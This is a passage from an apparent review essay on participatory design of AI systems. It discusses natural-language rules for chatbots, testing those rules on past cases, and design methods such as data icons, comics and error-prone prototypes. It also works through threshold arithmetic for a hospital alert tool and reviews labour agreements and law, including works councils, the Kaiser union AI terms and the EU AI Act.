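| Local tests | What is good enough, and whether to use the model | Can reveal a fault but not repair it |

People can rewrite an instruction to a large general-purpose model and see the effect within minutes. This is closer to relabelling a cardboard box than anything a conventional predictive model allows. To change a feminicide classifier, activists needed hundreds of labelled articles and specialists to retrain it, whereas the encyclopedia's editors changed the format of every answer by writing twelve rules in ordinary language.

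Participants lose precision when they write rules for a language model in ordinary language. If nurses and patients agree that the hospital's predictive tool should recommend discharge when its score is above 0.90, the software will apply exactly that threshold. With a language model, they might agree on the sentence "Recommend another night whenever there is doubt." Everyone can understand and discuss it, but nobody knows how much doubt will trigger that recommendation. The group can find out only by running the model on old cases. Suppose it recommends another night for 60 of 200 patients who went home safely. The group may decide that this is too cautious, reword the sentence and try again.

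Without such tests, participants have little assurance that the model will follow their instructions. Writing instructions and testing them on old cases is a reasonable substitute for setting the threshold, if participants are given those cases and the time to study the results. None of the projects described here did this.

Participants have more than settings on someone else's product if they could take what they made with them when they left the supplier. The encyclopedia's rules, the newsrooms' archives and a hospital's collection of test cases would work with another company's model, perhaps after some rewording. Participants usually could not take a model fine-tuned on the supplier's own computers. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that fine-tuning and memory features give users some control, but that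 most users have little influence on how companies create the models. Participants have therefore gained ways to shape how a tool behaves in their own setting, but have even less influence than before over the model's original data and objective. Elmqvist and colleagues expected this division, and the encyclopedia supports their view, though it is a single case without a measured result.

### When the supplier replaces the model

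None of these studies reports what happened to participants' decisions after a supplier changed its model. If the supplier of the encyclopedia chatbot's model released a new version, the twelve rules would stay the same, but the new model might follow them less closely. For example, a sentence that kept the old model from sounding chatty might have no effect on the new one.

The developers could rerun the 20 exchanges from the workshop. If the new model breaks a rule in a share *q* of its answers, and the tests are independent, the chance of finding no violation in *n* tests is

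(1 − *q*)ⁿ

With 20 tests, this chance is still about 5 per cent when *q* is 14 per cent. A clean result would therefore be weak evidence that the model breaks the rules in fewer than one answer in seven. Equally strong evidence that the rate is below 1 per cent would take about 300 clean tests. Even at 1 per cent, a chatbot that answers 10,000 questions a day would give 100 bad answers a day. Someone also has to read the 300 test answers. A second language model could do it faster, but its supplier has also shaped which answers it classifies as condescending.

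Editors could run such tests in the recurring workshops that Enni and colleagues recommend. If the new version fails, the encyclopedia can rewrite the chatbot's instructions, change supplier or take the chatbot offline. It can keep the old version only as long as the supplier offers it, unless a contract provides for longer access.

Open-weight models reduce this dependence. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers adjusted in training, so anyone with suitable computers can run the model. An encyclopedia could keep the same version for years, until its editors were ready to replace it. A newsroom could run a model on its own machines without sending unpublished material to a supplier.

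People who download a model still had no part in making it. Tseng and colleagues point out that developers typically release the weights without the training data, and that the largest models are hard to examine without a lot of computing power. Suresh and colleagues add that a central organisation has to train a foundation model, whether or not it releases it. Running a model also costs money and needs technical staff, so a small newsroom might swap dependence on an AI company for dependence on a university or a grant, as the feminicide activists did. An old version will also fall behind newer models, and the institution will come under pressure to replace it.

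Open weights also don't determine who makes decisions within the institution. If the encyclopedia runs an open-weights model on its own computers, no supplier can change the chatbot overnight, but the managers can still drop any of the twelve rules.

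## Changes to the methods of design

People's contributions to a workshop depend heavily on the materials in front of them. The usual materials of participatory design, such as mock-ups and storyboards, mostly represent screens and tasks. A cardboard version of the hospital's discharge tool would not show how the records define a safe discharge. The encyclopedia's editors could put their rules into words only after they had corrected real answers from a prototype. Researchers have tried new ways of showing people data and errors, mostly in small studies. Nearly everything they have written about participation after release is still a recommendation.

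### Data that people can pick up and move

In *Foregrounding Data in Co-design*, Seidelin, Dittrich and Grönvall (2020) point out that workshops have usually dealt with data indirectly, through what appears on the screen. Participants discuss what a button should do, while a database specialist decides outside the workshop what the system can record. Seidelin and her colleagues wanted people without technical training to redesign the records too.

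The researchers worked with Industriens Uddannelser, a Copenhagen organisation that coordinates vocational training for Danish industry. It shared a database with unions, employers' associations and colleges. The database listed the members of more than 160 local education committees, and the organisations' records often disagreed. After observing and interviewing the administrators who kept the database up to date, the researchers ran three workshops of about two and a half hours each, with six, nine and six people.

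For the first workshop, they made a movable icon for each type of entry in the database, such as a building for a school and a graduation cap for an education programme. They added blank icons for anything missing. The participants laid the icons on an empty sheet, agreed on what each one meant and arranged them by how they were connected, first in rows, then in a triangle and finally in a circle. Later they moved the icons to a two-metre-square poster with a grid of organisations and activities, which prompted them to ask who produces, shares and uses each kind of data. One participant found the grid restrictive after the empty sheet, but also noticed that most of the icons had ended up in a single organisation's column.

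Moving the icons exposed faults in the database. An employers' representative has to come from a firm in the right association, but there was no icon for a committee member's employer, so a participant made one from a blank. The database marked an empty seat only as a "vacancy", without showing which organisation had to fill it. It also had no proper place for the colleges' own representatives, so staff had registered colleges as unions or employers' associations. Anyone who later trained a model on those records would have had no reason to suspect that some of the unions and employers' associations were really colleges.

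The participants sometimes confused a person with the record of that person. In the third workshop, one of them drew a stick figure called Peter, whose details were in three separate systems because he sat on a committee, inspected companies and examined apprentices. The group could then discuss which facts about Peter one system should hold for all the others. People designing the discharge tool would likewise have to distinguish a patient's safety at home from what the record shows about it.

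Seidelin and colleagues report that the six people who had used the icons made more systematic proposals about data in the second workshop than the three newcomers did. But those six had also been maintaining the database for their organisations, so they may simply have known it better. The researchers analysed video excerpts they had chosen as the best illustrations, did not run an ordinary workshop for comparison, and published before anyone had rebuilt the database. Their study is good evidence that administrators can criticise and extend a data structure after an hour or two with suitable materials, but it does not show whether the resulting system was better.

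They also worked on an ordinary database, where a new field is useful as soon as staff start filling it in. A predictive model also needs past records, so icons for the discharge tool would need to show more information. The one for "lives alone" might carry a note that nurses had filled in this field for 40 per cent of patients, mostly the oldest. *Co-designing Data Experiments*, a follow-up by the same researchers, introduces two tools, the Data Sphere and the Data Experiment Template, that staff use to explore data sources they have chosen themselves.

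### Eight comics about a housing algorithm

A method from the United States comes closer to what a trained model requires. *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (2023) concerns a county that uses an algorithm to help decide who gets scarce housing. The algorithm uses government records to estimate each homeless applicant's chance of three events over the next 12 months: more than four visits to an emergency room, a mental health hospital stay paid for by Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes), and a booking into jail. It converts these estimates into a score from 1 to 10, which determines the applicant's place on the waiting lists.

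The county had explained all this in long technical reports. The researchers turned the reports into eight short comics, one for each stage from formulating the problem to collecting feedback. Each comic sets up a decision and leaves an empty panel for the participant's own idea. The researcher uncovers the last panel, which shows the county's actual choice, only after the participant has answered. Twelve people who had been homeless, four county workers and five staff members of non-profit services took part. They met the researchers individually, because they might not have spoken freely in front of each other, but each saw anonymous ideas from the other groups. Sessions averaged 108 minutes.

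The three events are stand-ins for the harm of being homeless, chosen from what the records contain. A man who sleeps outside and avoids hospitals may get a low score even though he is in great danger. Someone who has lived on the street can point this out without knowing any mathematics, if somebody tells them what the model predicts. The comics do this, and they also let people object that the county is solving the wrong problem. The food charity's paired comparisons left no room for that kind of objection.

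The county had been using the algorithm for more than two years, so participants were criticising decisions that others had made. A team could use the same comics before building anything, with its proposal in the last panel. It would also have to allow time for participants to reconsider, since some went back to earlier comics once they understood more of the system.

### Prototypes that make mistakes

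Designers often test software that does not exist yet by having a hidden person simulate its responses, a technique called the Wizard of Oz. The hidden person usually gives correct answers, so designers do not learn how users will cope with wrong ones. *Wizard of Errors* (Jansen, 2023) describes a tool for inserting machine-learning errors into these tests. Design students who tried it on a simulated image-recognition system had trouble representing errors realistically.

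Part of the difficulty is that nobody knows what mistakes a model will make until it is trained, and those mistakes tend to cluster. Suppose a hidden researcher plays the discharge tool for 40 past patients and gets four of them wrong, which is 90 per cent accuracy. Eight of the 40 do not speak the local language. If the researcher picks the four errors at random, the chance that all four fall among those eight patients is less than one in a thousand. A real model could easily make all four errors in that group if its training records contained few such patients, and it would then be wrong for half of the group. Running the session twice, once with scattered errors and once with clustered ones, would let nurses see that the same overall accuracy can have very different consequences for particular groups of patients.

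Participants can also try to predict the AI's failures. *Towards A Process Model for Co-Creating AI Experiences* (2021) describes a procedure in which an AI practitioner fills in a card for each thing the AI can do, with its inputs, its outputs and details of the training data. The participants build a paper interface, then spend about 15 minutes using cards on types of error to list what could go wrong with their design. Afterwards they add explanations for users and ways of collecting feedback that could improve the model. This takes very little time or money, but people can list only the failures they can imagine.

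Participants can provoke real mistakes from a language model, so there is no need to simulate them. For *PolicyPad*, Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025) first observed 19 workshops over 15 weeks, in which nine mental health experts helped OpenAI draft rules for how a chatbot should answer people who ask about their mental health. The experts discussed and voted on rules, often in a shared spreadsheet, and wanted a quicker way to find out what a rule would do. The researchers therefore built an editor in which a group writes rules together while each member tests them privately on a model given the current draft as its instructions. Anyone can copy a revealing answer into the shared document for the group to discuss.

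Eight groups with 22 experts in mental health and law tried it, using realistic cases from their fields. They wrote more rules not found in published sets, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, than a baseline did. Many of the new rules specified when the model should refer someone to a human professional, or which facts it should ask for early in a conversation.

This is the closest anyone in these studies has come to writing instructions and testing them on cases before agreeing to them. But a new rule is not necessarily a good one, and a better test would have other therapists and lawyers judge the model's answers without knowing which rules it had been given. Feng and colleagues also admitted only people with at least two years of client work and an advanced degree, completed or in progress. No clients took part, though they might have had views on how it feels when a chatbot begins by asking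 for information.

### Participants who train the model

The most direct way to give people influence over a model is to let them train it. *Using Interactive Machine Learning to Support Interface Development* (Katan, Grierson and Fiebrink, 2015) describes an attempt to do this in six music workshops with an arts centre for adults with learning, physical and sensory impairments. Many of these adults could not play conventional instruments. The researchers made 12 digital instruments, which turned movements in front of a camera or another sensor into sound.

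In interactive machine learning, a person demonstrates a movement and pairs it with a sound, and the software fits a small model to a few examples. The person tries the result, adds or removes examples, and retrains the model, without programming. Expert musicians had already built instruments this way. The researchers expected to do the same during the workshops, so that someone who could move only one hand would get an instrument trained on that hand's movements.

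The attempt mostly failed. Participants had trouble choosing gestures that the software could tell apart, remembering them and repeating them consistently. They also struggled to understand how their examples produced the instrument. With more than about five gestures, participants became frustrated and the models became less accurate.

Instruments that the researchers had trained beforehand worked better, especially if they responded continuously to movement. People moved around to discover the available sounds, then settled on a few positions that were easy for them and switched between them. One popular instrument chose among four drum samples based only on where a person was standing, so people could dance as they liked. For some others, the researchers trained a model to output a number and divided its range into 10 or 12 parts, each with a sound. They could change the number of parts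 on the spot without retraining. Between workshops, they trained new instruments on movements like those they had seen.

The participants therefore influenced the models mainly through developers who watched them, which is closer to user-centred design than the original plan was. The plan's failure does not prove that people with learning disabilities cannot train a model, because the team answered questions but gave no formal instruction, and the room was busy, with several instruments to try. The team also noticed no clear difference between how the disabled participants and members of the public used the instruments. Katan and colleagues relied on observation and conversation, and did not compare their instruments with ones that a programmer had adjusted by hand.

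Parke-Wolfe, Scurto and Fiebrink (2019) later gave the job of training to therapists and teachers. With music therapists, teachers and children, they designed a toolkit that lets these adults build an instrument for a disabled child by demonstration. An adult who knows the child well can take the time to choose good examples. But the adult is a proxy for the child, although a child who dislikes the result can show it at once by refusing to play.

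Music is a favourable case because a player hears a wrong sound within a second, and it does no harm. A nurse who trained a small model to advise on discharge would wait weeks to learn whether its advice was right, and a patient cannot adjust her illness to suit a model as the musicians adjusted their movements. In a hospital, training a toy model on 50 old cases is probably more useful as a lesson. Nurses could remove everyone over 80 from the examples, retrain the model and see whose scores change.

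### Teaching without steering

People cannot judge choices they do not know exist, but whoever explains the choices can influence their judgement. Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues (2026), in *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design*, faced this problem in workshops about AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf. Groups of eight and six members of the public, including priests, students and retired people, first heard a brief introduction to AI, with good and bad examples and some possible consequences. They then completed stories about an agent that had done something extraordinary or awful, and built imaginary agents from materials such as Lego, modelling clay and magazine cuttings.

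The researchers came from a computer science department and admit that they were not objective. Their choice of examples may have nudged participants towards particular ideas. Their remedy is to stay aware of their biases and work to reduce them, but it is hard for anyone else to check whether they have done so.

The order of a session offers more protection. In the housing study, people gave their own ideas before seeing the county's choice. Chen and colleagues tracked when the educators' ideas came up, so they could at least separate initial concerns from responses to their example. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would randomly assign participants to an introduction built around either a successful tool or a failure. If the two groups' designs differed greatly, the introduction would be shaping them.

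Teaching participants too little can also bias the outcome, since people who don't know that a threshold is adjustable will accept the one they are given. In *Participatory Design of AI Systems*, Zytko, Wisniewski and colleagues (2022) warn that participants with a computing background may use terms the others don't understand, and that people who know little about AI may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish. In *Guiding Principles for Participatory Design-inspired Natural Language Processing*, Caselli, Cibin and colleagues (2021) recommend explaining a system by comparing it with devices people already use. They also warn researchers not to assume that participants are experts or that they know nothing about technology.

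How much teaching participants need depends on the decision they are making. The heart-failure patients took an online course and a webinar before designing a whole tool. People choosing a threshold mainly need to know its consequences in numbers of patients.

Explanations also have to reach the people who made the proposals. At a third workshop, 43 people from government, industry, research and charities looked at the 14 objects from the first two, judged whether such agents were feasible and placed them on a timeline from 2025 to 2035. These participants were new, so the original designers could not hear why an expert thought their agent was unworkable, or argue back. Schneiders and colleagues had wanted a wide range of views, but now suggest keeping the same people throughout. That would help participants learn, but it would favour those with time for several workshops.

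### Twenty more cases or 130 fewer false alarms

Suppose the hospital is choosing a tool that warns nurses when a patient is likely to become seriously ill. Of 1,000 patients, 100 will become seriously ill. With threshold A, the tool catches 70 of them and raises 80 false alarms. With the lower threshold B, it catches 90 and raises 210 false alarms.

Nurses, patients and managers can debate whether catching 20 more cases is worth 130 more false alarms. If a nurse needs 20 minutes to check each alarm, the extra ones take about 43 hours. A patient might think the extra work is worth it, while a nurse might ask who will look after everyone else during those hours. If the group decides that missing a case is as bad as ten false alarms, it should choose B, which adds only 6.5 false alarms for each extra case it catches.

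The hospital introduces the tool with threshold B. Only 50 of the next 1,000 patients fall seriously ill, perhaps because a mild winter brings in fewer frail people. If the tool still catches the same share of ill patients and wrongly flags the same share of the others, the numbers change as follows.

| Per 1,000 patients | A, 100 fall ill | B, 100 fall ill | A, 50 fall ill | B, 50 fall ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
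| Cases caught | 70 | 90 | 35 | 45 |
| Cases missed | 30 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| False alarms | 80 | 210 | 84 | 222 |
| False alarms per case caught | 1.1 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 4.9 |

B now raises 4.9 false alarms per case caught, up from 2.3. Compared with A, it catches only ten more cases and raises about 137 more false alarms, or nearly 14 for each extra case. The group was willing to accept up to ten false alarms per extra case, so by its own standard it should now prefer A. The agreement needs reopening even though the model and the group's views have not changed.

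The formula for the discharge threshold assumed that the model's probabilities were correct, but here they have become too high. If the model's scores were accurate before and the error rates hold at every threshold, the odds that a patient will fall ill are now

old odds × (50 / 950) / (100 / 900)

so a patient with a score of 0.20 has a real risk of about 0.11. An engineer could correct the scores with this formula. The hospital should therefore record the group's judgement that a missed case equals ten false alarms, as well as the threshold. With that figure, staff can work out a new threshold without repeating the whole debate. They may still need to repeat some of it. At 4.9 false alarms per case caught, about five alarms in six are false, and nurses might start to ignore them, which nobody considered when the group chose B.

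### When to reopen a decision

Elmqvist and colleagues want oversight of every significant change, but this would not catch the mild winter, because the hospital changed nothing. An agreement also needs triggers based on results, such as a rule that the group will meet again if false alarms exceed four per case caught. Bratteteig and Verne worried that AI systems change unpredictably, and such a trigger does not require anyone to predict the change.

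In *Co-Producing AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) propose a scheme that covers a system's whole life. Before release, citizens and experts would decide how long a model counts as valid and what should trigger a redesign or a return to the previous version. After release, regular audits would check the system against its original aims, and a standing committee or citizens' assembly could recommend updating, suspending or withdrawing it. They also ask how to renew people's consent when a system's functions change, who pays for the audits, and how a project retains its knowledge as members leave.

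They do not say what a good trigger would look like, and setting one is hard. If the hospital checks the figures after every 100 patients, it should expect ten to fall seriously ill, but by chance alone about 6 per cent of checks will show five or fewer. With one check a month, there is about an even chance that illness will appear to have halved at least once in a year when nothing has changed. Over 1,000 patients, a fall from 100 to 50 is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the hospital has to wait longer to see it. It could use the monthly figures as a reason to look more closely and call a meeting only if the change lasts.

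The trigger can also go off because the tool is working. Suppose that 100 patients would fall ill without help, the tool correctly flags 90 of them, and nurses respond in time to prevent half of those 90 illnesses. The records will then show 45 cases caught and 255 false alarms, or 5.7 per case, because a patient whose illness was prevented looks the same as one who was never in danger. The number of missed cases should stay near ten if treatment is working, but fall to about five if fewer people are at risk. Numbers that small vary a good deal by chance, so doctors would have to read a sample of the files to tell which has happened. People at the meeting need to know this before they raise the threshold on a tool that is preventing illness.

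Other events could each trigger a meeting without any statistics, such as a new version of the model, a new use for the score, or a set number of complaints from one group of patients. The agreement should also specify which threshold applies until the meeting. Otherwise, a supplier could leave a disputed threshold in place for months while people try to schedule the meeting.

None of this has been tested in the work described here. Mushkani and colleagues based their scheme on a literature review and four three-hour workshops in Montréal with 20 researchers, industry practitioners and civil-society advocates, but no lay citizens. They say that nobody has evaluated the scheme in practice. One passage, on how community feedback about errors led to the collection of more data, reads like the result of a trial, but they describe no project in which this happened.

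### Four schemes for the whole process

Besides these separate methods, researchers have published several broader guides. None of the four below reports a trial of its scheme as a whole.

Caselli and colleagues offer nine principles for language technology. Three describe participatory design: it involves conflict as well as consensus, it is never finished, and a community may take shape only during a project. Three concern the tools. Language data belong with the people who produced them, involving a community takes more than copying its texts from the web, and developers should "never stop designing". Under the remaining three, researchers should treat generated text as a means to serve people, accept a community's refusal, and balance the demands of funders against those of participants.

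They used two invented stories to help derive six of the principles. In one, a designer helps a Romanian village of about 600 people, many of whom speak a Ukrainian dialect, to run a community radio station. The volunteers cannot fill 24 hours a day, so the designer turns to GPT-3, an early large language model. The model cannot handle the dialect and produces prejudiced remarks about the villagers. The story illustrates why developers should plan from the start for communities to adapt a tool, but it is weaker as evidence because its writers decided how it would end.

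Their only data come from a search of the main archive of language-technology papers for the word "community". The search returned 100 papers. Nine of them engaged with a community of speakers, and none gave the speakers an active part in design. But the nine do not include Nekoto and colleagues' 2020 paper on Masakhane, so searching for one word probably missed other projects too.

In a proposal for a conference panel, Zytko and colleagues pose six questions instead of laying down principles. They ask who should run participatory AI projects, which parts of a system people can design, how they take part, what researchers do with the results, how people with different expertise can work together, and which problems persist. They criticise researchers who describe a single workshop or focus group as participatory design. They also raise the issue of who owns what participants create, which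 the other schemes hardly address. If nurses write a set of test cases that a supplier then uses to sell its tool to other hospitals, the nurses may reasonably want a share or a veto.

Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025), in *Recommending With, Not For*, deal with recommender systems, which choose the songs, articles or products that people see. They want users, creators and other affected people to share decisions from the definition of the problem, including whether it calls for a recommender at all, to monitoring after release. They are more specific about evaluation than the others. People can judge from their own screens whether a list is useful, but often not whether the system is fair. A listener who sees no local musicians among ten songs cannot tell whether the system under-recommends them or has correctly predicted her taste. Participants therefore need summaries across many users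 and a say in which summaries to produce.

Researchers have tried a small part of this proposal. Ekstrand and colleagues describe work by Smith and others, who presented mathematical measures of fairness to focus groups on social media and dating sites. Smith's team encouraged people whose content or profiles these sites recommend to define their own measures. Most of the rest depends on tools that Ekstrand's team lists as missing, such as evaluation methods that non-experts can use and recommenders that a community can adjust without programming. Ekstrand's team expects to start with small systems and build global ones by combining many local designs.

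| Scheme | Basis | Most useful addition |
|---|---|---|
| Caselli and colleagues | Experience and two invented stories | Plan for adaptation, and accept refusal |
| Zytko and colleagues | Proposal for a panel discussion | Settle who owns what participants make |
| Mushkani and colleagues | Literature and workshops with 20 professionals | Agree in advance what reopens a decision |
| Ekstrand and colleagues | Literature and examples from several fields | Let participants choose how to evaluate the system |

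The schemes call for participation to begin before anyone has chosen a technology and to continue after release. But Caselli's team says no checklist will suit every community, while the Montréal scheme sets out phases and questions for any AI project. A design team can follow both if it treats the phases as a list of decisions to share with participants and lets participants choose how to share them.

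A small charity could not follow all four, and a hospital would struggle to. The people consulted in Montréal thought participation throughout a system's life could work if everyone's role was clear from the start. One of them added that monthly meetings would continue only if the budget covered community members' childcare and travel.

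## Changes to who holds the power to decide

Money for childcare and travel can keep people coming to meetings, but it doesn't oblige anyone to act on what they decide there. The Norwegian metalworkers of the 1970s had good methods, but their unions had also signed agreements that employers had to honour. If participation depended on those agreements, better workshops are not enough for AI, and something else has to create similar obligations.

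Existing arrangements give people different rights: to be informed, to be consulted, to veto a system, to own part of it or to withdraw from it. A hospital that only has to inform its nurses about a discharge tool can install it the next day, but one that needs their consent first has to find out what they object to.

### An expert at the employer's expense

Employees of a private company in Germany can elect a works council to represent them in dealings with the employer. The employer has to tell the council in good time about plans to use AI at work and discuss them with it. Since 2021, the law has treated an outside expert as necessary whenever a council has to assess an AI system, so the council no longer has to show that it needs help. The employer pays for the expert, but the two sides still have to agree on the person and the fee, which can cause delay.

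An expert could tell the council that the discharge tool has an adjustable threshold and explain what moving it would do. Ehn thought unions needed to have this kind of knowledge independently of management. But knowing about the threshold doesn't give the council the power to change it.

The council's strongest power comes from an older rule that requires an employer to get its agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If they cannot agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides. The rule would apply to the discharge tool if the tool recorded which nurses overruled it. The council could then withhold its agreement until the hospital settled who may see those records, and might bring up the threshold in the same talks. It would have much less leverage over a tool that kept no records about staff,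 even if that tool was dangerous for patients.

In January 2024, a Hamburg labour court showed how narrow the rule can be. A works council wanted to stop its company from letting staff use ChatGPT. Staff used it in a browser through private accounts, so the employer could not see what they did. The court therefore found no monitoring that the council could veto.

### Four disputes at Kaiser

American hospitals have no works councils, so staff who want enforceable rights over AI usually need a union contract. In August 2025, Kaiser Permanente, a non-profit health insurer and hospital operator with more than 240,000 employees, agreed terms on AI with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of them. Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026) observed the talks and describe them in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*. Seventeen union and seventeen management representatives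 met six times, for two or three days each time.

They disagreed about four matters in particular.

| Issue | What the unions wanted | Management's objection | What they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| When staff get involved | From "inception", when someone defines the problem | Often feasible only once implementation planning starts; the word would invite formal complaints | Staff input, at stages that "may include" identifying problems |
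| Which AI tools Kaiser already uses | A complete inventory | Perhaps impossible in such a decentralised organisation | A joint task force discusses current technology |
| Overruling the AI | Protection for staff without a professional licence too | Licensed clinicians already make the decisions by law | People can intervene "as appropriate" |
| Existing technology committees | Seats for the unions | Confidential, financial and specialised decisions | The task force instead |

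Under Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *AI and Technology* (2025), a task force with five members from each side shares information, discusses planned systems and makes recommendations, but it cannot veto a tool. Kaiser's firmest duty is to inform the union of any new AI for monitoring productivity or performance, and even this depends on "local practice". Most of the agreement provides for consultation, in Delgado and colleagues' terms.

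The more promising part is that Kaiser's 3,500 or so unit-based teams, in which frontline staff and managers from one department meet regularly, will receive training in how to propose uses for AI. A ward team could start with a problem, such as patients waiting for someone to arrange care at home, instead of commenting on a discharge tool that managers have already bought. But the negotiators did not settle how a team's idea would reach the people who choose and pay for technology.

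Kochan and colleagues call the agreement a landmark but acknowledge that its statement of values sets no clear, enforceable limits. Before the talks, Kochan had presented both sides with his own framework for involving workers, and both could comment on a draft of the report. These ties would tend to make the report favourable, so its criticism deserves particular weight.

The agreement survived a pay dispute that included a five-day strike in October 2025 and a four-week strike by one union early in 2026. Kaiser then ended national bargaining, and the parties attached the AI terms to each local contract. Kaiser Permanente's *Alliance unions ratify new contracts* (2026) reports that the unions had ratified 52 contracts by April. OFNHP (2026), one of the unions, told members that moving terms into local contracts made them easier to enforce through formal complaints, though its examples were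 pay, benefits and working conditions. Even if this is also true of the AI terms, a union could file a complaint if Kaiser failed to announce a monitoring tool, but not if a threshold was too low, because Kaiser promised nothing about thresholds.

### A say, a safeguard or a veto

In October 2026, Diaz reported in *The new voice in health system AI decisions* that workers at Kaiser, the hospital company HCA and Mayo Clinic shape AI investments and the design of tools. A month later, *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, described a nurse who spends a week looking for someone who can override the AI system that schedules her shifts. During one shift she encounters at least eight kinds of AI, including a software "nurse" meant to help discharge patients. An older man throws a shoe at its screen because he wants to talk to a human.

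Wells and Park assembled the fictional nurse's day from the experiences of real nurses, so it shows what can happen but not how often. They also found that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without telling them who is responsible for errors. In a 2024 survey by National Nurses United, 29 per cent of respondents said they could not override AI with their own clinical judgement, according to Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts*. The union campaigns against AI in nursing, and its members may have more complaints than other nurses.

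Both accounts could be accurate, because a few representatives can influence investments while most nurses first see a tool on the ward. Kaiser's agreement is evidence that staff will have a voice, but not yet that they have redesigned anything. Its task force had to start within 120 days of ratification, so it was not due to begin until around August 2026.

How much power nurses at HCA hospitals have over AI depends on which description of their contract is right. Healthcare Brew reports the union as saying that Mission Hospital in North Carolina cannot use AI without union approval under its 2024 contract, which would give the union a veto. But National Nurses United, in its own announcement of that year's HCA contracts, described the new language as giving nurses "a say in the implementation" of technology such as AI. A hospital can listen to nurses about implementation and then go ahead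 anyway. At another HCA hospital, in San Jose, a contract running to 2030 protects nurses from replacement by technology, according to National Nurses United. This could save jobs without giving anyone influence over the technology's design.

A lawsuit against Mayo Clinic illustrates why people want such rights in writing. A former research operations director sued the clinic in 2026, alleging that it demoted and fired her after she warned that AI projects were cutting corners on privacy and safety, according to MedCity News' *Kaiser Nurses Protest CEO's AHA Appearance Over AI Concerns* (2026). Her allegation doesn't disprove Diaz's report, but employees have little say in decisions if they can be fired for objecting.

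More nurses' contracts are including safeguards on AI. Nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian won their first in a tentative deal after striking for more than a month (Fortune, 2026). The contracts at Montefiore and Mount Sinai also include safeguards (AJMC, 2026), as does a tentative agreement for more than 25,000 University of California nurses (MyNewsLA). "Safeguards" could mean anything from advance notice to a veto, so the number of contracts is a poor measure of nurses' power.

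### Tools that nurses stopped

The best evidence that organised staff changed what a hospital did comes from Kaiser nurses outside the Alliance. The California Nurses Association represents about 25,000 of them. The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026) reports that in summer 2024 Kaiser began testing call-centre software that rated the empathy and tone of nurses and patients. Nurses signed a petition demanding privacy for patients and respect for their own judgement. The tests ended that November, though managers told union representatives that they might resume. The union also stopped a pilot that would have used cameras in place of the nurses who sit beside confused patients.

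In both cases the union affected whether Kaiser used a system, not how developers built it. The timing suggests that the petition worked, but Kaiser may have had other reasons for ending the test, and it declined to discuss the tone software. None of these accounts describes a contract that changed a model's data, objective or threshold.

Even the right to be informed has proved hard to enforce. The nurses' contract requires Kaiser to announce new technology, but the union says Kaiser sometimes doesn't, so it asks members to report any AI they encounter and keeps its own count. Kaiser refused to give The Markup a list of its systems, citing security and operational reasons. One known system, Preventus, helps determine when patients go home, as the hypothetical hospital's tool does.

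In July 2026, about a dozen of these nurses protested outside a conference in Denver where Kaiser's chief executive was speaking. He told the audience that Kaiser was fully committed to involving them in its work on AI. One nurse on the union's bargaining team wanted nurses not just to be involved but to determine how and when Kaiser uses the technology. Vinasco (2026) reported in *Kaiser nurses to picket across Bay Area over staffing, AI concerns* that the dispute was still going on in September, when nurses planned pickets across California.

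### What the EU AI Act requires

A law could give such rights to people without a union. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, does this only to a small extent. It requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. In 2023 the European Parliament had wanted employers to consult representatives with the aim of reaching an agreement, but the final text left this out. The duty to inform was due to apply from August 2026, along with the other rules on high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these rules, to December 2027 at the latest for systems used in employment.

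Public bodies and some private firms must also assess how certain high-risk systems could affect people's fundamental rights. The Act's introductory notes suggest they could involve representatives of the affected groups in these assessments. Courts use the notes to interpret the law, but the notes impose no duties of their own.

The EU AI Act addresses participation in design in Article 95, which covers voluntary codes of conduct. Companies can adopt codes that promote diverse development teams and stakeholders' participation in designing AI, but the law doesn't require them to. The Act also lets countries and collective agreements give workers stronger protection, so German works councils keep their rights.

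For some systems, the Act's prohibitions do more than any of these provisions for participation would. Since February 2025 it has banned most AI that infers employees' emotions at work. Software like Kaiser's tone test would probably be illegal in a European call centre, without anyone having to petition against it. A ban protects people who have no time for meetings. But lawmakers can use one only when they know in advance that a whole type of system is unacceptable, and they could not have written the right discharge threshold into law.

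### Guardians of a language

Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster belonging to five Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand, relies on controlling the data. In 2018 it asked speakers of the Māori language to read sentences aloud. About 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours in ten days, and Te Hiku used the recordings to train its own speech recognition system.

Te Hiku Media regards itself as the guardian of the recordings, not their owner, and named its licence after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori word for guardianship. Outsiders need permission to use the material, and they must respect Māori values, keep to what the speakers consented to and pass the benefits back to Māori people. An ordinary open licence would have let a company train a product on the recordings and sell it to the people who made them.

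Te Hiku is the clearest case here of an organisation having both formal control and a say in how developers build a model, because it held the data and also decided what data to collect and which models to train. The licence alone did not make this possible, as Te Hiku also had speakers who trusted it and staff who could build the system.

The licence also can't protect recordings that Te Hiku doesn't hold. OpenAI trained Whisper, its speech recognition model, on audio from the web that included te reo Māori, and Te Hiku objected publicly. Patients who wanted to copy Te Hiku's approach would find it harder to start, since the hospital already has their records.

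### People without a contract

Many people contribute to AI systems or influence them without any agreement that covers what they do. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* draws on interviews with 12 of them: researchers, developers, activists and people who produce or label data. It treats information as a precondition for consent, and consent as a precondition for agency.

One interviewee moderates an online community as a volunteer and knows that companies train language models on it. She can accept this or leave a community she cares about. Another had a contract as a paid content moderator and saw sample material before she agreed, but she had not consented to the job she ended up doing. Her employer gave her violent videos from the war in her home country, and she didn't realise that her work was also training an AI system.

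A mental health specialist who labels therapy sessions can turn down one she finds too distressing and receive another. This modest right lets her refuse a task without giving up the job, but it gives her no say over what the company does with the finished model.

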